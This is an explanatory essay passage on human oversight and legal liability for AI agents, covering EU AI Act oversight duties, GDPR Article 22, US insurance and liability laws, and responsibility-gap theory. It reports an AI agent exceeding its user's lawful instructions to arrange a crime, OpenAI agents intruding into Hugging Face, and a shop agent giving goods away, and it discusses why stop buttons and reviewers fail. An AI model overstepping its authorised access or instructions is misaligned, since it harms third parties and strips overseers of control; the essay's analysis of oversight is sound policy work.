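Companies could test their reviewers by planting errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch, and comparing how often they override the machine with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. At the invoice company, where real fraud turns up about once in 200 working days, planted forgeries are almost the only practical way to estimate c. With 100 of them, the company could measure a catch rate of 50% to within about 10 percentage points. It would also need to follow up the payments that clerks block, because a clerk could catch every forgery by refusing everything.

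Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss one. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often a computer fails, because operators would stop trusting it. In the formula, this would raise f as well as c, so the company would have to measure both to know whether planting errors had helped.

Having people practise on live work adds errors when the machine is more accurate than they are. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong and the clerk gets 5% wrong, having the clerk process a tenth of them unaided raises the overall error rate from 1% to 1.4%. The company could avoid this by having the clerk practise on last year's invoices, including the forged ones, since the right answers are already known and mistakes do no harm.

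## Laws that require a person to oversee the machine

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that requires people to oversee AI. It entered into force in August 2024, but a 2026 amendment postponed its oversight duties, which don't apply yet. The duties cover only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

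### Which agents the law covers

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. It is exhaustive, but the European Commission can add new uses.

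Suppose the invoice company also buys an agent that reads job applications, rejects most of them and passes a shortlist to a recruiter. This agent is high-risk because Annex III includes recruitment. The invoice agent can send €40,000 to a fraudster with nobody watching, but the Act's oversight duties don't apply to it because paying suppliers isn't listed as high-risk.

A system's autonomy has almost no effect on its classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a person to the process. Angene (2026) points out to employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a human makes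 the final decision. The Act therefore requires an overseer for a tool that only ranks applicants but not for an agent that spends the company's money. This follows from the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, though it does little for the supplier who had to borrow money to pay wages.

Some systems with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for someone else's assessment. The law firm Paul, Weiss mentions administrative recruitment tools that don't limit anyone's access to a job. An agent that only books interview rooms would probably qualify, but one that scores applicants would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A vendor also could not avoid the rules by splitting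 the screening agent into harmless-looking parts, since the draft guidelines treat linked agents with a shared high-risk purpose as a single system.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a vendor sold the invoice software as an assistant for any office task, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk under the draft guidelines unless the vendor's contracts, manuals and advertising consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. If the vendor did exclude hiring and the invoice company used the agent for it anyway, the company could take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

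### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, even though autonomy hardly affects the system's classification. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

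The provider must also enable the overseer to do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the screening agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent reads scanned CVs badly, and can see if it suddenly rejects twice as many applicants from one region |
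| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter remembers that a low score may be wrong, even after hundreds that seemed right |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 62 predicts performance in the job or only measures how well a CV matches the advertisement |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, or fill the post without the agent |
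| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter can halt the screening before more rejections go out, without losing any applications |

The requirement about automation bias is weaker than the others because the provider must help the overseer stay aware of the bias but doesn't have to show that the overseer resists it. Even doctors trained in AI literacy followed wrong advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the screening agent's vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter must review per hour.

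Article 14 requires a specific number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to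 help make decisions about them.

Suppose 3,000 people apply for jobs at the invoice company, and the agent rejects 2,700 and shortlists 300. If 2% of the rejections are wrong, the agent has rejected 54 suitable people. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist will never see them. At three minutes each, reading every rejected application would take 135 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 would take five hours, and the sample would contain about two of the 54.

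The sample would do little to help the other 52 unless it revealed a pattern. If both mistakes involved parents who had taken a career break, the company could correct the agent and screen all 2,700 again. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it doesn't specify how many rejections the recruiter should read, or for how long.

### The right not to face a purely automated decision

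Applicants already have some protection under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still put their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

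Article 22 protects individuals, so it often covers an applicant rejected by the screening agent but not a supplier that is a company dealing with the invoice agent.

The word "solely" gives employers a reason to add a person who does very little. If a recruiter clicks "confirm" on each rejection, the employer can argue that a human made the decision. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), uses a stricter definition of oversight, in which at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

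Courts have also looked at what the person actually did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the screening agent's score might count as the decision if the recruiter nearly always follows it.

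But Article 22 is better suited to correcting individual decisions than to finding faults in a system. An applicant who contests a rejection may get that decision changed, while the other 53 may never suspect that anything went wrong.

### The postponement and the missing standards

The AI Act's duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first date applies to the screening agent.

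Many systems will have longer than that to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an Annex III system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its provider substantially modifies it later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor that launched a screening agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers without meeting Article 14 until it substantially modified the agent. Vendors often replace an agent's underlying model, so how long an agent stays exempt may depend on whether a new model counts as a substantial modification.

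Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without explaining how to measure it, and standards are supposed to supply that detail. The Commission had proposed tying the deadlines to when the standards were ready, but as Paul, Weiss explains, lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.

A draft European standard on human oversight came out in August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes sections on how quickly someone must react, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft's categories of oversight include continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact, so oversight under the draft doesn't seem to mean that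 a person approves every action.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes a stricter view in its non-binding guide to Article 14. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to approve. It is wary of letting a system act first and having a person reverse the action later, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. But it acknowledges that there are often too many actions for a person to approve each one.

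In one of AESIA's examples, a system proposes an insulin dose, and a doctor approves or adjusts it before the patient loads the pump. This could work for a few doses a day, but many automated pumps on the market adjust the flow of insulin every five minutes, which would require 288 approvals a day for each patient. For these pumps, a doctor can set safe limits and review the results, but can't approve each dose.

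The Commission also plans guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements. Until the guidelines and standards are final, a company preparing for December 2027 has the text of Article 14, a draft standard, and national advice that would be very hard to apply to a fast agent.

### How well the rules fit agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's basic approach doesn't suit agents. In their view, it assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that human users stand between a system's output and its effects. But an agent can take on new tasks, use new tools and act without a user in between.

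Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that many agents may fall outside the high-risk class. One example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. In a later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Running a shop isn't in Annex III, so a similar agent in Europe would probably need no overseer under Article 14. That may be the right result for losses this small, but it is harder to defend for an agent that controls a large company's payments. The draft guidelines reduce the problem for general-purpose agents, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge, but their test is based on how vendors describe their products, not on how much harm an agent could do.

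Another criticism, made by Gardhouse and colleagues, is that providers must specify oversight measures but nothing clearly obliges deployers to put complex ones in place. AESIA's guide, however, states that the deployer must implement the provider's measures. The Act partly supports both readings. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which could include a rule that a recruiter must check a sample of rejections every day. But it doesn't explicitly require them to carry out every measure the provider lists, and it leaves them free to organise how they do so. A court or the final guidelines may have to settle the question, which matters because only the deployer can give the recruiter enough time for these checks.

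Providers have a similar difficulty with the companies that supply their models. The vendor of the screening agent must help the recruiter understand the agent's limits and notice its failures, but may have built the agent on another company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues think the information that model developers must share is too general for this purpose. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers treats loss of control as a risk they must assess, but contains little on specific measures for agents, such as emergency stops.

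Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that stop buttons will work. A mechanism that shuts an agent down after certain events requires someone to have predicted those events, which is difficult if the agent keeps meeting new situations. Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which some actions don't have. A manual stop button requires neither, but it still has the problem Wiener raised, which is that the operator must know in time to press it. If the invoice agent sends 300 payments a minute and the manager takes two minutes to react, 600 payments will go out before the agent stops.

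The same objection is much weaker for the screening agent, because hiring can wait. The company could hold all rejection letters for a week while the recruiter checks a sample. During that week, stopping the agent would be safe and reversing a rejection would be easy. Once the company has filled the job, a reversal may be worth very little to the applicant. Delaying the step that is hard to undo can therefore make a stop button more useful, if the work can wait.

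Delays and checks reduce the benefit of using an agent, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that effective oversight can undermine an agent's "core value proposition", which is that it works on its own. In the hiring example, reading all 3,000 applications properly would take the recruiter 150 hours. If the law required this, the agent would save almost no time, but it would save most of those hours if the law required the recruiter to read only a sample. The lost benefit is a good reason to choose the form of oversight carefully, but it doesn't show that oversight is unnecessary. If an agent is profitable only because nobody checks its rejections, some of the profit may come from harm to the people it wrongly rejects.

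### Leaving the final decision to a professional

Some American states have chosen a simpler rule for health insurance. Insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment because they consider it medically unnecessary, and software increasingly helps them decide. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has prohibited AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

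Arizona passed a similar law in 2025. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Unlike Article 14, these laws usefully specify what kind of person must decide and what that person must consider. They also focus on decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve treatment automatically. This focus reduces the harm a poor reviewer can do. A doctor who wrongly overturns a denial costs the insurer money but doesn't take treatment away from anyone, whereas a clerk who wrongly blocks a payment harms an honest supplier.

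The best-known evidence on how such laws work predates them and is discouraging. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or procedures Cigna would cover for it. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

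Many states already expected a doctor to review such denials, and California had long required one to make decisions about medical necessity. Cigna disputed the report, saying the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The reporting doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can't have read the patient's file, so a licensed professional made the final decision but applied almost no judgement to it.

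The newer laws might prevent this, because they describe what the doctor must consider. A regulator could check the insurer's logs against that duty, and an average of 1.2 seconds per case would be hard to defend. But neither law sets a minimum time for each case, so their effect depends largely on whether regulators ask for the logs. An insurer could also appear to comply by having its software write a plausible summary of the patient's history for the doctor to sign.

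### Oversight that makes a system look safe

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objected more broadly to such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people behave when working with algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing the underlying problems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that official.

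The experiments on approval requests and automation bias support the first part of Green's argument, at least for rare errors and hurried reviewers. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the policies. Some might have given up the algorithm, while others might have used it without a reviewer. The argument applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relies on a reviewer alone, since the Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain despite those requirements. The insurance laws rely more on the doctor, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

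Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, makes a similar point about private companies in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Htin argues that laws require oversight without ensuring that the overseer is capable of it. For example, a hospital AI might detect tumours from patterns in an image that are too subtle for human eyes. A doctor can't check such a finding by looking at the same image, but could order a biopsy.

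Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it. For the screening agent, this would mean showing in advance that recruiters can find and reverse its mistakes.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) discusses how an authority might check compliance. A checklist based on Article 14 is simple to use, because an inspector can confirm that the stop button exists and that the recruiter attended a training course. But a system can pass every item and still have ineffective oversight. The list also has no obvious end, since it could go on to cover details such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift they should work.

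Planted errors, like the forgeries for testing the invoice clerk, measure oversight more directly. AESIA recommends that providers include a "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs so that deployers can see whether staff notice. It would run only in test environments, because a false output in live use could cause harm. The invoice company could put the files of 40 clearly suitable applicants among the agent's rejections and give the recruiter the usual time to review them. If the recruiter found 10 of them, the catch rate would be 25%. At that rate, even a recruiter who reviewed all 2,700 real rejections would miss about 40 of the 54 suitable applicants.

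The recruiter may try harder during such a test, and the company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so someone must decide what rate is good enough. A rate of 25% might be acceptable if the agent makes few mistakes and rejected applicants can easily appeal, but not if the recruiter's review is the only protection against discrimination.

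The test could also show why oversight fails. If the recruiter rescued 30 of the 40 files when given twice as long, the main problem would be time. If they did no better, they might need more information, such as the agent's reasons for each rejection. Htin suggests showing when a model is working outside the range of its training data. Authority is harder to test with planted files. A recruiter may notice a mistake but let it stand because managers complain about anyone who overrides the agent too often, so the company would also have to look at how managers treat recruiters who override it.

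If the recruiter has enough time, information and authority and still misses most errors, more oversight of the same kind won't help. The company would then have to use the agent for fewer tasks, find another way to check it, or stop using it. The draft European standard allows for cases where a person can't intervene in time. A law that required proof of effective oversight would also have to specify what happens when nobody can provide that proof.

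## Laws that make a person answer for what the machine does

When a recruiter or clerk misses an error despite every oversight rule, liability rules decide who bears the loss. One advantage they have over oversight duties is that nobody has to keep up with the machine while it works. A court can take months to examine a payment that took a second. But the court can only order compensation from a person or a company, and some philosophers doubt that there will always be one it would be fair to hold liable.

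### How makers lose control

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described accepts the consequences, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

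Matthias argues that this division stops working as programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer controls the order of the steps but can still read the rules. A neural network contains only numerical weights, so people have to infer what it has learned by testing it. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, and it keeps changing after the tests are over. Finally, an agent may act where its maker can't see it, so the maker may learn of a fault long after the damage.

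One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted the delay.

Matthias also thought that an operator cannot supervise such a machine if it has better information than the operator or works too fast. Society could stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

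The invoice agent fits much of this account. Its developers can't tell from its weights whether it will act on a particular forged letter. But they can know that an agent with the power to change bank details will sometimes act on a forgery. Matthias dismisses this kind of answer in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. That seems too strict. A vendor that expects its agents to pay about 100 fraudsters a year, and still sells the agents, has made a choice about those payments even if it can't identify them in advance.

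Matthias also treats blame and liability mostly as one problem, although the law often makes people pay for harm they couldn't control, as when employers pay for their employees' mistakes. The gap is therefore harder to close for blame than for compensation, and hardest in criminal law, where serious offences usually require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. The user intended no crime, the workers may not know they are involved in one, and the agent can't have intent in law. Krook would make users liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This would close the gap, but partly by punishing people for outcomes they didn't intend, which is close to the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

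### Blame that lands on the nearest operator

After real accidents, people usually find somebody to blame, although Matthias worried that there would be nobody. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

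In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to shut off emergency pumps that would have helped. Headlines blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but kept the reactor running.

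Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misread the situation. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still officially worked, and the failure is counted as the pilot's.

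She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The operators had no way of seeing the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. Operators may be most exposed to blame when they were visibly at the controls and the press reports the accident before investigators find the cause.

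A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, and the operators in them did make mistakes. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and discourage people from using their legal rights. The clerk at the invoice company is in a similar position to the operators. An internal report could accurately record that the clerk forwarded a forged letter, but leave out who dropped the approval rule and who decided how closely a letter had to match the supplier's record.

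### The defence that California removed

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this defence before the bill. Its example of a failed attempt involves Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

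Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about how a system behaved. The final text expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted.

Suppose someone sues the invoice agent's vendor in California. AB 316 bars the vendor from arguing that the agent made its own decision. But the vendor can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the agent accepting such a letter, and that the company should have phoned the supplier. The responsibility gap can therefore return through a dispute about foreseeability, because AB 316 doesn't guarantee that any person or company will be liable.

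### How English law would assign the loss

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement in July 2026 on unintended harm caused by AI. The statement covers private law in England and Wales and isn't binding. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies, so this one may well influence them. Few AI cases have reached the courts, and for now the statement is mostly an informed prediction.

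The taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with most harm from AI. It reasoned that AI has no legal personality and can't be liable itself, so courts must allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved. Courts would look first at any contract between those parties, and otherwise usually at the law of negligence.

According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, a claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, and that this caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. A careless user, or the developer of a tool with one narrow purpose, is more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't foresee everything people will do with it. A professional who doesn't check an AI's output is probably negligent, and one who doesn't use AI at all may be too, if a competent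 colleague would have used it.

A developer who issues updates to fix safety problems may be more likely to owe a duty of care, which seems to give developers a reason not to fix them. A&O Shearman thinks the fear of being found negligent for not updating will probably outweigh that incentive.

Vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, is less reassuring. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. If a clerk negligently harms an outsider while working, the outsider can recover from the employer without showing that any manager did anything wrong. If an AI agent does the same thing, the outsider has to show that someone was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising it. A company that replaces its clerks with agents might therefore become harder to sue.

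An exception applies to duties that the law doesn't let anyone delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital is likely to be liable if an AI system harms a patient the hospital had a duty to protect, even if it wasn't negligent in using the system. Suppliers awaiting payment generally don't have this protection.

Causation can be hard to prove because a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. Unless someone can reconstruct why the agent accepted the letter, nobody can be sure that a better-designed agent would have refused it. The taskforce thought courts could draw conclusions in the claimant's favour when a defendant had failed to keep records. Where several breaches combined to cause one harm, the claimant might only have to show that the defendant's breach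 contributed materially to it.

The taskforce also distinguished between criminal misuse of an AI system and the system's autonomous acts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who isn't generally liable for a stabbing because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI system's own decision is less likely to break that chain. The taskforce considered it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer would be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

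This is a good answer to much of Matthias's argument. The legal test is whether people could foresee the kind of act, which is much easier than predicting the act itself. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But the taskforce accepted that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops further. A very capable agent might cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

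### Strict liability for defective software

Under English law, the victim usually bears the loss if nobody was at fault. The main exception for AI is strict liability, under which the defendant must pay even if nobody proves carelessness. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products that cause death, injury or damage to private property. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that the Act probably covers an AI system only if it is built into something physical, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, plans to review whether the Act should cover software that isn't part of a physical product.

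The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

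Suppose the software in an automated insulin pump delivers a dangerous dose and injures a patient. Under the new rules, the patient wouldn't need to identify the programmer's mistake. The manufacturer could still defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. Strict liability therefore doesn't fully close the responsibility gap.

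The directive won't help much when agents lose money, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by companies for their own losses. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property (unless they use it only for work), and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but later dropped it.

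### Who pays for the forged letter

The invoice company sent €40,000 to a fraudster, and the real supplier had to borrow money to pay wages. The supplier's claim for the unpaid invoice is simple. The company normally still owes it €40,000, since paying a stranger doesn't settle the debt, and the supplier doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Once the company pays the supplier, it has paid twice. The fraudster owes it the money but has probably disappeared.

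The remaining claims depend on which kind of rule applies. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical strict liability rule that covers financial losses. Neither the EU directive nor the English product rules cover them.

| Claim | What the claimant must show if fault is required | What the claimant must show under broad strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against the company, for the cost of borrowing | The company owed a duty and was careless, for example by letting the agent change bank details without a phone call, and this foreseeably caused the loss | The company's agent caused the loss |
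| Company against the vendor | The vendor owed a duty and left out a reasonable safeguard that would have stopped the payment | The agent was defective and the defect caused the payment |
| Company against the developer of the underlying model | The developer should have foreseen this use and failed to guard against the risk | The model itself was defective and the defect caused the payment |
| Company against the clerk | The clerk ignored warning signs that a careful clerk would have noticed | Usually nothing, since strict liability is normally aimed at owners and manufacturers |

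The supplier may not need the first of these claims if its contract covers the cost of late payment. If it has to rely on negligence, English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses unless the parties have some special relationship.

The company's best claim is probably against the vendor, under their contract. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, say €12,000, the company will be at least €28,000 short even if it wins. A court may also reduce damages in a negligence claim if the company was partly at fault. Pinsent Masons gives the examples of a user who ignores instructions or fails to intervene when errors first appear. If the vendor's manual recommended phoning suppliers about new bank details, the company would have trouble explaining why it didn't.

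The vendor might argue that the fraudster broke the chain of causation, as the attacker does in the knife example. This argument is weaker here because checks on bank details are meant to prevent fraud, so a careful vendor would have planned for it.

Contracts settle much of this dispute because the parties had already dealt with one another. It can be less clear who answers for an agent's actions when they affect an outsider, as when OpenAI's agents intruded in 2026 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

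### A responsible person for every machine

Some people want the law to establish in advance who is responsible for what a machine does. An essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center proposes that an individual human should be responsible at all times for the activity of any machine, and that everyone who organises, operates or owns a technology should share responsibility for errors, "down to the last shareholder."

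A named individual is easy for a victim to find but may be unable to pay. That person may also have no more control over the machine than the safety driver in the Uber crash, who was held liable while the company was not. A rule that includes shareholders gives victims access to more money, but most small shareholders have even less control than the clerk. Naming someone makes more sense if that person can change how the machine works. The finance director could bring back the approval rule, so naming the director would be fairer than naming the clerk.

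Several American states have considered bills that combine a ban on legal personhood for AI with rules on who must pay for the harm it causes. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) describes Ohio's version, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property, managing a company or bearing liability. The user or owner would be responsible for any direct or indirect harm, whether they used the system as intended or misused it. A developer could be liable if a defect caused the harm, and couldn't reduce its liability just by calling a system "aligned".

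Under this bill, the invoice company would be liable for all the harm its agent does to others, and could pass a loss on to the vendor only by proving a defect. This is defensible to the extent that the company chose to drop the approval rule and benefits from the savings. It is less fair where only the vendor could have fixed the problem, unless customers can negotiate better contracts with the vendor.

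The bills that assign liability have made little progress. Thad Claggett is the main sponsor of the Ohio bill and chairs the House technology committee. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* quotes him as saying that none of the committee's AI bills is ready for a vote. A similar bill in Missouri would make owners or users responsible for harm. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports the state chamber of commerce's objection that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits. LegiScan's *MO HB1746* (2026) shows that a House committee approved a version 9–0 in March, but lists no later progress.

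Bills that only deny personhood have had more success in legislatures. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in 2026. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 and a Senate committee approved it, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April.

The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Public Radio Tulsa that without it companies might blame a car crash on the AI that was driving (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post criticising these bills, argues that banning AI liability doesn't make companies more accountable, since the law can already hold several parties responsible. The Air Canada case supports this argument, because the airline lost without any such law.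 Still, unless repealed, a ban would prevent a future legislature or court from treating an AI system with no money as the only liable party.

A different proposal puts the burden on developers. Aguirre (2023) argues that humanity should not build AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. *Keep The Future Human*, a website presenting his ideas, proposes limits on computing power and strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems. The liability rule would probably not cover the invoice agent, which does only one kind of work. The rule targets the systems with the greatest potential for harm, but a legislature would still have to define how general and autonomous a system must be for the rule to apply.

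### Whether the threat of paying makes people careful

Liability is also supposed to prevent harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that companies facing lawsuits will invest in testing and safety measures, though it offered no measurements of how much they do. The theory suits machines that act too fast for a person to stop them fairly well, because a vendor can add a safeguard months before an agent makes a payment.

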